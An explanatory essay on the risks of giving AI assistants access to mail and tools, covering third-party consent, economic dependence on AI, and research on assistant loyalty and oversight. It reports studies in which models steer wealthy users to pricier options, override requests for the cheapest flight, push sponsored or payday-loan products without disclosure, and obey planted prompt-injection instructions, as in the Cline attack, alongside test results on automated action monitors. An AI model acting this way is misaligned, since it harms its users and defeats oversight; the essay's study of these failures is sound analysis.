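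The encryption argument applies to apps like Signal but is much weaker against connecting an ordinary inbox. Standard Gmail messages aren't end-to-end encrypted, so Google can already read them. Connecting Gmail to an assistant gives another company access to the mail or adds a new use for it, but it doesn't remove any encryption that prevented Google from reading it.

Whittaker also asks for less than her language might suggest. She calls these assistants "an existential threat to Signal", but she asks that operating system companies document how the assistants reach data and let developers keep their apps out. In Geneva the journalist Kenneth Cukier asked whether she opposed AI agents as such or the way companies were building them, and she replied, "it's an implementation concern". An assistant blocked from Signal might still manage someone's calendar. Other companies would want to block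 assistants for less admirable reasons. Whittaker mentioned Spotify, which uses its listening data to sell ads and doesn't want other companies to have it.

### A friend's medical news

Suppose Maya connects her Gmail account to another company's assistant. Two years ago her friend Daniel emailed her that he had multiple sclerosis and asked her to keep it to herself. Maya has forgotten the email. When she asks the assistant to plan a weekend away with Daniel, it searches her mail for his name, finds the email and suggests a hotel with a lift.

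Maya may be glad of the suggestion, and so may Daniel. But the two of them agreed to very different things.

| What may happen to the email | Maya's agreement | Daniel's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail delivers and stores it | Yes | Yes, by sending it |
| The assistant reads it to plan the trip | Yes, as part of a permission covering the whole mailbox | None |
| The developer stores it with the conversation | Yes, in the terms of service | None |
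| The assistant saves the diagnosis as a memory | Only through a general memory setting | None |
| The developer trains a model on a summary | Depends on a setting she may never have opened | None |

Maya consented, but only in a limited sense. She saw on a screen that the assistant could read her mail, and she could have refused. But she couldn't have checked thousands of messages first, and she had no way to exclude any of them on that screen. People give broad permissions elsewhere too. A client who hands an accountant a box of papers usually hasn't read every page, but the accountant wants the papers for one job and gives them back.

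Daniel agreed to tell only Maya. Defenders of access can reply that he took a risk by writing to her, because she could have forwarded the email or shown it to a secretary who was booking the trip. Rothschild recommends this sort of human comparison, and it has some force. But to show a secretary the email, Maya would have had to find it, see Daniel's request and decide to ignore it, whereas she wasn't thinking about Daniel when she connected her inbox.

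Daniel can't protect himself by avoiding assistants, either. If he emailed his news to n friends, and each has an independent chance p of connecting their inbox, the chance that at least one assistant can reach it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 friends and a 10% chance for each, that is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The safeguards that defenders of access rely on do little for Daniel. Maya can disconnect her account or move to a rival. Daniel can do neither, because he isn't the developer's customer and doesn't know the assistant has read his email. Data protection rules may give him rights, but he can't use them until he learns what happened.

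The case against access can also rule out too much. If every use of Daniel's words needed his agreement, Gmail couldn't filter spam and Maya couldn't search her own mail. The objection from consent seems fairly weak against the lookup and much stronger against what the developer may do with the email afterwards. Daniel told Maya about his illness as a friend, and a friend would take it into account when choosing a hotel. He had no such reason to supply training material for a company's next model. A saved memory falls somewhere between, since it might help Maya plan the next trip but also keeps his diagnosis on file.

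Narrower permissions would help, but they could also make the assistant less useful. If Maya could have shared only this month's mail, and only for one evening, the assistant would never have found the diagnosis and might have booked a room up three flights of stairs. Some jobs, such as watching for messages from a child's school, need ongoing access. But Maya's permission stays in force until she remembers to withdraw it, even though she only needed help planning one weekend.

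### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how assistants, companies and governments behave in practice. The bargaining argument assumes that the assistant picks the hotel that suits Maya and Daniel, even when a different hotel would earn its developer more. MIT IDE, which is hopeful about agents, concedes that a user can't tell whether an agent found the best offer or had an incentive to promote a sponsored one.

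Competition can discourage only the abuses that somebody notices, so it matters who sees what an assistant does in a mailbox. The developers promise users control and rely heavily on approval prompts to provide it. These prompts protect Maya only if she reads them and can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Somebody also has to decide which assistants get access. Whittaker would let app developers refuse them, while Rothschild fears that platforms will refuse them to protect their own business. Daniel has no contract with the assistant's developer and no say over Maya's settings, so he has to rely on the law. It is unclear whether the law can protect him from a company he has never dealt with, or whether governments would still enforce it once firms and households depended on assistants every day.

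## The argument that economic dependence will outrun policy

Defenders of access and privacy campaigners mostly assume that a society that regrets giving assistants access to personal data and tools can change the arrangement. Users can disconnect their accounts, and legislatures can pass new rules. A third position holds that this ability weakens as assistants spread, because firms and households arrange their work around them until removing them is costly, a point called economic integration. On this view, countries will reach that point before their governments understand the harm, and the governments will then find the remedy too expensive.

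This position draws mainly on *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), which describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people insist on it, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But employers also need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had reason to keep people reasonably well off. If AI does most of the work, that reason disappears. Deliberate pressure weakens too, since a strike achieves little when the employer has a cheap substitute. Meanwhile, the companies that profit can spend their money influencing policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in permanent disempowerment, and possibly in human extinction.

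Applied to AI assistants, the argument is smaller and has five premises:

1. Each adoption pays the adopter.
2. Adopters rearrange their work around the assistant, and the skills it replaces lapse.
3. The cost of withdrawing therefore rises.
4. Firms that depend on assistants oppose limits on them.
5. Places that restrict assistants fear losing business to places that don't.

The conclusion is that a government that waits for clear evidence of harm will have lost the ability to act on it.

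One later objection to the original argument doesn't apply to this version. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes without saying so. The prediction of extinction does seem to need that assumption, because it requires machines that outperform people at almost everything. The prediction of dependence doesn't need it, because a firm could become unable to manage without the assistants of 2026 even if they never improved. The result, however, would be a society stuck with bad privacy rules, which is much less severe than extinction.

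### What firms gain and what they stop doing

Some of the best evidence on how firms come to depend on AI comes from a report on a slightly different subject, American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own servers. The Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the report in November 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's page for the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry covers how companies acquire these models and whether American alternatives are good enough. It concerns the models that products are built on, not access to users' email.

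The chairmen want firms to stop relying on Chinese models, but in a July letter they recognised that the models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Each day, Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

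The premise is weaker for firms that adopt an AI assistant because other firms are doing so. Some of them will find that it doesn't save money and drop it before they come to depend on it.

The evidence for the claim about lapsed skills is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it, so the loss can begin before the AI is any good at the job. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what people will do, and Airbnb's figures show how hard it is to test, because heavy use of an assistant doesn't establish that the user has lost the ability to work without it. If a person needed four minutes to summarise each case, 250,000 cases would take about 2,400 people working seven-hour days. Airbnb would be unlikely to hire that many people if it lost its models, and might just go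 without most of the summaries, as companies did when summaries were expensive.

A small firm can become dependent on AI assistants when one employee retires. Suppose an architect's practice employs an office manager at $60,000 a year and also pays $6,000 a year for AI assistants. If a government banned the assistants while the manager was still there, the practice would lose a convenience. If she retired and the partners decided not to replace her, the same ban would cost them a net $54,000 a year, plus perhaps $20,000 to recruit a new manager and teach them about the clients. Nobody at the practice chose to become dependent, but the partners would now have a good reason to ask their representative to oppose a ban.

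### Replacing Chinese models

Press coverage made the House report's estimate for removing Chinese AI models sound firmer than it does in the chairmen's own words. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised it as warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the years and billions describe earlier foreign technologies, such as network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The chairmen write that replacing AI models "can take months of work", but they fear "another costly rip and replace effort" if Washington waits five years.

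The companies' evidence suggests that replacing a model takes months rather than years. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, and told investigators that it could end most of its other uses almost immediately. A company under investigation has some reason to play down how much it depends on these models, but other reports also suggest that changing models is easy. AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reports that Mozilla's technology chief moved many of his daily tasks to a new Chinese model within days of its launch. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that a company might well use an open model for one task and Claude for another.

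Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only because an outside developer discovered it. A firm that uses Cursor could depend on a Chinese model without having chosen one. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

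All of these estimates are for replacing one model with another. The dependence argument is about the harder task of running a business without AI. DoorDash did not estimate how long that would take, and the chairmen, who want American developers to build a competing open model, had not asked it to. Firms could switch to a rival in months if a government objected to one assistant's handling of email, but switching would not help if the objection was to a weakness that every assistant shares, such as prompt injection.

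### Removing Huawei equipment

The chairmen's example of a late response is the removal of equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from American phone and internet networks. Small and rural carriers had bought it because it was cheap and worked. The dates and sums below come from the chairmen's foreword; the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator; and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) and *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026).

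| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2012 | The House Intelligence Committee warns that the equipment threatens American networks |
| 2020 | Congress provides $1.9 billion for removal, which turns out to cover about 40% of approved costs |
| December 2024 | Congress lets the FCC borrow another $3.08 billion |
| May 2025 | The FCC begins distributing the new money and gives most carriers a year to finish |
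| December 2025 | Carriers have completed 13 of 126 projects |
| June 2026 | Carriers have completed 53 of 126 projects, and most of the others have extensions |
| September 2026 | The FCC repays the loan from an auction of radio spectrum |
| May 2027 | Deadline for one later recipient, Level 3 |

The approved costs came to $4.98 billion, but by the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims for only about $1.5 billion of that. The work is still unfinished more than 14 years after the warning, and in an August notice the FCC told carriers when to file their next progress updates.

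Politics and funding accounted for much of that time. Congress took eight years to provide any funding and another four to provide enough. Carriers also blamed the weather and shortages of parts and labour. But the number of finished projects quadrupled in the six months to June 2026, roughly a year after the full funding arrived. This looks like a slow policy that eventually worked, and it counts against the idea that dependence makes reversal impossible.

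This example is less reassuring about assistants. The projects in the table belonged to companies with two million customers or fewer, and Congress agreed to reimburse their approved costs in full, which removed much of their reason to object. No government could easily reimburse every bank, hospital and architect's practice in the country. The carriers also got new equipment that did the same job, so they never had to run a network without any.

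### Opposition and the fear of losing business

A US government order briefly took two leading AI models away from their customers in 2026. According to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, an essay by the Chinese technology commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026) on the hidden spread of Chinese models abroad, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline for everyone. Without warning, customers in finance and healthcare lost a service they relied on, and security researchers protested publicly. The order stood for 18 days, and Anthropic got the models back online after agreeing to government reviews of new releases.

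If Wang's account is right, firms' reliance on these models didn't stop the government from acting or from winning concessions. But 18 days is a short test, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so few customers had to manage without any assistant.

Wang also argues that fear of being cut off, by a government or a supplier, is driving companies such as Cursor and the legal AI firm Harvey towards models they can download. The June order can't explain Cursor's choice, because Cursor released Composer 2 in March. But the incentive is real, and it suggests that dependence could weaken policy even without lobbying. A firm worried about losing its assistant can move to one that runs on its own servers, where neither the developer nor a regulator can easily change what it does.

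There is less evidence on whether places lose business. Most of Europe still lacks both Gemini Spark and Muse, so a comparison with places that have them may become possible. But a few months without two products won't have led many companies to relocate, and the absence of either product doesn't prove that a regulator kept it out.

Governments have accepted commercial losses when they saw a threat to national security, as the United States did over Huawei. They might not do the same to protect someone like Daniel, whose friend's assistant read about his illness. His loss is private, and a finance minister may well think it matters less than a new data centre or a few thousand jobs. The fear of losing business is therefore probably a stronger obstacle to privacy rules than the security cases suggest.

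### The case that institutions have time

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. Their view is relevant to the dependence argument, although the paper announces a research organisation and does not reply to that argument directly. A firm can connect a mailbox in minutes, but it takes much longer to redesign jobs, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade staff to change their habits. Regulators can use that time to learn what assistants do.

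*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. The comparison weakens the dependence argument, because governments regulate electricity's price, its safety and who may sell it, even though no country could give it up. Firms that can't do without a technology often want rules that make it reliable. So even if assistants became impossible to remove, governments might still be able to limit what data the assistants read.

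Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that electricity left people with plenty of work to do, and therefore with leverage over employers and governments. That is a serious reply if AI replaces most labour, but while the architect, the client and the regulator all still have jobs, it is a much weaker argument against a rule limiting an assistant to this month's email.

Kapoor and colleagues also don't think that existing institutions will cope without help. They want serious reforms, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. They also criticise people who protect the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They think slowing change can provide more time, but that someone has to make use of it.

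The disagreement is partly about two speeds. Suppose the cost of withdrawing from assistants grows by a fraction g each year, and a government takes L years to act after the first serious warning. The delay multiplies the cost by:

(1 + g)ᴸ

Congress took eight years to fund the removal of Huawei equipment. If the cost of withdrawal grows by 25% a year, it will be about six times as high after eight years. At 5% a year, it rises by only about half. Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to expect slow growth in this cost, but much less reason to expect a short delay, because legislatures are human organisations too, and the slowness that delays adoption may also delay their response.

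The adoption figures support parts of both views. Fortune cited a March 2026 study by Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, in which Chinese models made up 41% of open-model downloads. Downloads don't show how many firms use a model or rely on it. DoorDash's experience is more informative about reliance. The company had adopted 25 families of models and could stop most of its uses of them at once, so it used models widely but mostly didn't depend on them, as one would expect if organisations change slowly.

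But the same investigation gives reason to doubt that governments would notice if use deepened. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not reflect either company's use. The chairmen needed seven months, document requests and company briefings to gather their findings on three firms. Airbnb did not have to tell anyone outside the company about its 80,000 exchanges a day.

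### Signs that policy had come too late

The dependence argument would look right if a regulator had documented serious harm and had the legal power to impose a modest limit, but repeatedly backed down because of the disruption. One such limit would be allowing an assistant to read only the messages a task requires. Whether a government can still impose a limit like this is a better test than high usage, which alone would not show that dependence had outrun policy. It is also a better test than whether anyone could ban assistants, since a government may only want to narrow their access.

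Such a limit should be fairly easy to impose on assistants that run on a developer's servers. OpenAI or Google could change what its assistant reads with a software update, whereas workers had to remove Huawei radios from towers by hand. A program like OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines, would be much harder to change. If many business users moved to such programs, it would therefore be a worse sign than the same growth in ChatGPT or Gemini.

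If regulators kept extending a deadline for narrower permissions and hardly any firms complied, that would also suggest the regulators could no longer enforce it. Extensions are tolerable while the work is getting done, as it was when completed Huawei projects rose from 13 to 53.

Governments could find out how much institutions depend on AI assistants before a crisis. A hospital or bank could switch off its assistants for a day, as firms test their backup power, and record which jobs stopped and how long staff took to resume them. If essential work resumed within hours, the hospital could cope if a regulator suspended its assistant. If nobody left at the hospital knew how to do the work, a suspension might endanger patients, and the regulator would have to leave the assistant running while the hospital trained people.

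## Does an assistant with access act for its user?

People who argue for access assume that an assistant will make better choices for its users if it knows more about them. Experiments from 2026 support this only in part. Some models use what they learn about a person's finances to recommend more expensive products, occasionally to someone who has asked for the cheapest. Many will favour a sponsor if the company running them suggests it. Outsiders can sometimes redirect an assistant by planting text for it to read.

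### More expensive recommendations for wealthier users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports about 325,000 trials testing whether assistants treat rich and poor users differently when both make the same request. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba each chose from a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. Prices never changed, so a model could affect what a user would pay only through the options it recommended.

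The 32 invented users, all called Alex, differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait had two possible values, and the researchers used every combination. Sixteen users therefore had a high net worth and sixteen had money troubles, with the same mix of other traits in each group. The requests gave no clue to income. In the main test, the model could look up each fact about the user with a tool, but it didn't have to.

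The model returned five recommendations each time, and the researchers took their average price. They then calculated what they call the discrimination gap:

gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to low-income users

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain that had enough valid trials. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps on flights and insurance. The table shows six of the models.

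| Model | Gap on flights | Gap on insurance, per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, but its flight recommendations hardly changed. A model can evidently retrieve information showing that its user is rich without this affecting what it recommends.

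Priyanshu and colleagues also compared these results with those of an assistant that knew nothing about its user. On flights, personal information raised the average price for wealthy users by $85 and lowered it for low-income users by $51. On insurance, it raised the price for wealthy users by $172 a month and lowered it for low-income users by $14, a drop that could be chance. In both domains, access moved wealthy users towards pricier options more than it saved low-income users money.

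### Tailoring or steering

Wealthy travellers may well prefer a direct flight in a better cabin, and a human assistant who knew them would book one. The more expensive insurance plans that the models recommended to richer users also had lower deductibles and broader cover. Priyanshu and colleagues concede that when someone simply asks for a flight, a higher price doesn't prove that the assistant has served them badly.

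The researchers also had users ask for the cheapest option, which removes most of this doubt because the assistant no longer has to guess what the user wants, and the cheapest flight is the same for everyone. Yet when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users. Models that recommended a more expensive flight rarely mentioned that a cheaper one existed or that they had weighed price against anything else.

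The gap was much smaller in the other two models for which the paper reports this comparison, at $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8. Opus had the largest flight gap averaged over all kinds of request, but nearly all of it disappeared when the user asked for the cheapest flight. Opus therefore seems mainly to have been guessing at preferences the user hadn't stated, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash overrode a stated one. The paper's most damaging result depends heavily on one model, though even a $20 gap is hard to defend as good service.

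Users did better when they gave a price limit. Asking for a flight "under $200" brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, but again not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with this user's income. It can't easily reinterpret a number that way. But a user who hasn't looked at any fares may not know what limit to set.

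### Hiding personal details

One possible remedy is to hide the user's financial information from the assistant. When the researchers did this, the flight gap fell from $198 to $4 for Opus 4.8 and from $177 to $17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking other facts left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. Hiding the user's job raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial information still available to it.

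The experiment's design almost guaranteed that blocking financial information would succeed, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds. The wealthy and low-income groups had identical mixes of jobs and neighbourhoods, so a model that couldn't see their finances had no other way to tell them apart. In real life, executives usually do have more money than hourly workers, and a user who hid their bank statements might still reveal their wealth through a job title or an address.

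Another set of trials was closer to how people use assistants. Instead of a profile, the model got an inbox of ten emails, two about each part of the user's life. When it had access only to the subject lines, which were the same for rich and poor users, there was no significant gap. When it could open every email, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as with the profile.

Restricting Opus 4.8 to two emails widened its flight gap to $248, from $59 when it could read all ten. This is probably because models chose the emails about money first, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 97% of trials, and then had no other information to offset what they found. A cap on how many messages an assistant may open is a poor privacy control if the assistant chooses the messages. A permission limited to messages about the trip would work better, although today's connectors seldom offer one.

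Information about the user can also leak to the seller. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can infer how much a buyer would pay from the way an AI agent describes the buyer it represents. The seller could then raise the price, which was fixed in the study by Priyanshu and colleagues.

Their study has other limits. The users were invented, each made a single request, and nobody told the models not to profile them, an instruction that might have helped. The gap arose without anyone paying for a better position in the lists or asking the models to favour expensive options, so the study doesn't show how an assistant would behave if sellers were paying its developer.

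### Assistants with sponsors

A company that runs an assistant may earn more from one answer than from another. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, give the example of Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's whole shopping history to recommend products. Amazon sells its own goods and advertising, and it doesn't tell users how the assistant weighs these sales against their interests. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that Amazon has exploited it.

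Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when they face such a conflict. They assigned 23 models to help customers book flights. They asked each model to prioritise a few sponsoring airlines but left it free to decide. This request was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes and its customers don't see. Each model then had to choose between a sponsored flight and an otherwise similar unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

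Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers whose requests suggested they were well off, and 49% of the time to poorer customers. An assistant with access to a user's mailbox could find signs of wealth there, even if the request contained none.

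Wu and colleagues also had customers ask for a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway. On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases, though they didn't lie about prices or flight times.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models were only following instructions, as people usually want them to, and that the test is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users today. Both points are right, and the experiment shows instead how little a company would have to do to make a model steer. But obedience doesn't explain all of the results. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most moved in that direction, though many stopped well short. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended sponsored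 flights more often, in many cases above 90% of the time. A company that wanted a loyal assistant therefore couldn't assume that telling the model to be loyal would work.

A simple request can protect users from sponsored recommendations, but only if they think to make it. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models.

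Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic about harmful products. They told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans, and then had a user describe money problems. The two OpenAI models brought up such loans in all 200 trials. The researchers doubt that better-informed users or price-comparison sites would solve this, which leaves the models' safety training as the remaining safeguard.

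These tests don't measure whether people buy what models recommend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. The share was about the same, 26.8%, with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, it rose to 61.2%.

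Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but hardly anyone could identify the books it was promoting. However, the persuaded participants were about as likely as the rest to keep their book rather than swap it for a dollar. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others, whereas being talked into a flight at twice the price would cost the user more.

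Sponsored persuasion of this kind seems to be rare outside the laboratory so far. ChatGPT shows ads below the answer, separate from the model's text. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for paid content in the outside tools that assistants reach through MCP. They found signs of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%. They could not check servers that require a login, which include many that handle private accounts.

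Where ads existed, only 9.3% carried an explicit label. This matters because labels seem to work better on AI models than on people. In experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues review, a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, although the effect was weaker when agents were told they worked for a booking platform. If an assistant can't recognise an ad, it can't discount it or tell its user about it.

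*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to explore how a platform could subtly favour a product through the questions its assistant asks. If a sponsoring hotel has a fine pool, the assistant might ask about pools and never about noise. The guest answers truthfully, and an unbiased ranking then puts the sponsor first. An assistant that had read the guest's complaints about earlier hotels could in principle make up for the missing question, so more access might help the user here. Sellers can also influence the assistant directly. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much extra a seller could charge an AI shopper by adding a marketing cue to a product. The AI shoppers also strongly favoured whatever they saw first.

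Assistants don't have to be salesmen. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant has no reason to protect any one merchant's revenue, and can show a buyer alternatives or tell them that nothing meets their needs. It adds that merchants who want a sales agent should build their own and disclose what it is. The argument is persuasive as long as the assistant's developer doesn't take commissions or sell ads that depend on the answer.

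### Instructions planted by outsiders

An assistant with no sponsor can still end up acting for someone other than its user. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates commands from material to read. If a stranger writes to ask for a firm's accounts, the secretary who opens the letter knows it didn't come from her boss. A model can usually tell too, but prompt injection attacks exploit the times when it can't.

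An assistant is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources, and can communicate with the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", as Krebs on Security explains. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, because an attacker needs private data to steal, outside content in which to plant an instruction, and a way to send the data out.

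Email assistants tend to have all three. A mailbox is full of private information, anyone can write to it, and sending replies is a large part of the assistant's purpose. *Agentic Email* (2026) adds that many websites reset passwords by email, so an attacker who controls the assistant might get into other accounts. The essay describes a safer arrangement in which the assistant can read mail but has no internet connection, and leaves its drafts in a plain text file for a person to review. The architect who wanted to move Thursday's meeting would then still have to do the work the assistant was supposed to save, sending the email and changing the calendar.

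In January 2026, an attack on users of the AI coding assistant Cline began with a prompt injection. Cline's developers used an automated Claude session to sort problem reports, which anyone could submit. According to Krebs on Security, an attacker submitted a report with an instruction embedded in it, then used several other weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update. Thousands of systems ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full access to the machine, though their owners, who trusted Cline, had never agreed to install it. The attack didn't go through anyone's mailbox, and when *Agentic Email* appeared in February, its author had heard of no major breach caused by an email assistant.

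Developers can repair some weaknesses once testers find them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such repair to Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the automated check on the assistant's actions missed some of them. Anthropic strengthened the check, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and the check caught about half of those it would previously have missed. Across all the attacks, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

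### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026 another outside company, Trajectory Labs, compared how well Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resist prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts against each model and setting. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or enabling fraud.

| Product and model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
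| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with an automated action check | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, with an automated action check | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

For Codex, these percentages correspond to 42 successful attacks with the check and 137 without it, so the check stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. The choice of model made an even bigger difference, as Claude models with no check resisted far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one.

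Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published it, alongside a study of human approval, to explain why it was making Auto mode the default. By then, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which could change its result. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the browser with its own software, so it did not test the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. This matters most for OpenAI, whose model did worse on browser tasks. The testers had refined their attacks against an earlier Claude model, which should, if anything, have put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

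Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, seeing no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. But ten attempts at the same scenario are bound to resemble one another. If they are so alike that the test amounts to only 72 independent trials, the upper limit is about 4%.

Even a very low success rate can mean many successful attacks, because sending an email costs an attacker almost nothing. If an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts were sent to a million people whose assistants read their mail, it would succeed against about 1,000 of them. Real attackers can also change their wording after each failure, whereas the scenarios in the test were fixed.

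## How much of what assistants do does anyone see?

Nobody can correct an assistant that has favoured a sponsor or obeyed a planted instruction until someone notices. Developers and their customers record much of what assistants do, but people read only a small part of those records. Who can read them depends largely on how the user accesses the assistant.

### Visibility by type of account

The architect who asked Claude to move a meeting had a personal account. The same model could have done the job under a business contract, inside another company's product, or through a program on the architect's own computer.

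| How the architect uses the assistant | What the architect's firm can see | What the model's developer can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal account | Little beyond the sent email and the moved event | The whole conversation, some of which its staff or contractors may read |
| Business contract | Depends on the plan; some administrators can retrieve records of each action | The whole conversation, though the contract may bar people from reading it |
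| Another company's product, built on the model | Whatever that product shows | Separate requests that it can't reliably join into a task |
| A program on the architect's own computer | Files on the machine, if the firm knows the program is there | Separate requests, or nothing if the model also runs on that computer |

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Suppose a scheduling company builds a product on Claude, and moving the architect's meeting takes six requests. The scheduling company can tell that the six belong together because its own software sent them, but Anthropic receives them mixed in with requests from thousands of other customers. Anthropic explains in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it can read the conversation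 attached to a request but has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session. So if one agent reads a contract and a second emails a summary of it to a stranger, each request may look ordinary by itself.

The customer's view is also incomplete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, describes this at HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build agents from templates. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform and the business writes the instructions. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use the agents, and those customers can't inspect the underlying model's behavior. If a Breeze agent sends a client the wrong contract, each of the three companies may have part of the explanation.

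A program like OpenClaw keeps its records on the user's machine. This helps privacy, especially with a downloaded model, because then no AI company receives the user's mail. But it also means that only the machine's owner can check what the program did, and the owner may not look. Some owners, like the victims of the Cline attack, never chose to install the program.

### Anthropic's count of human involvement

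Anthropic's February 2026 study is the best evidence on how often people take part in what agents do. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as sending a message) from its API. Claude then read each call in context and judged whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the result. Anthropic also studied sessions of Claude Code, where it can follow a task from start to finish.

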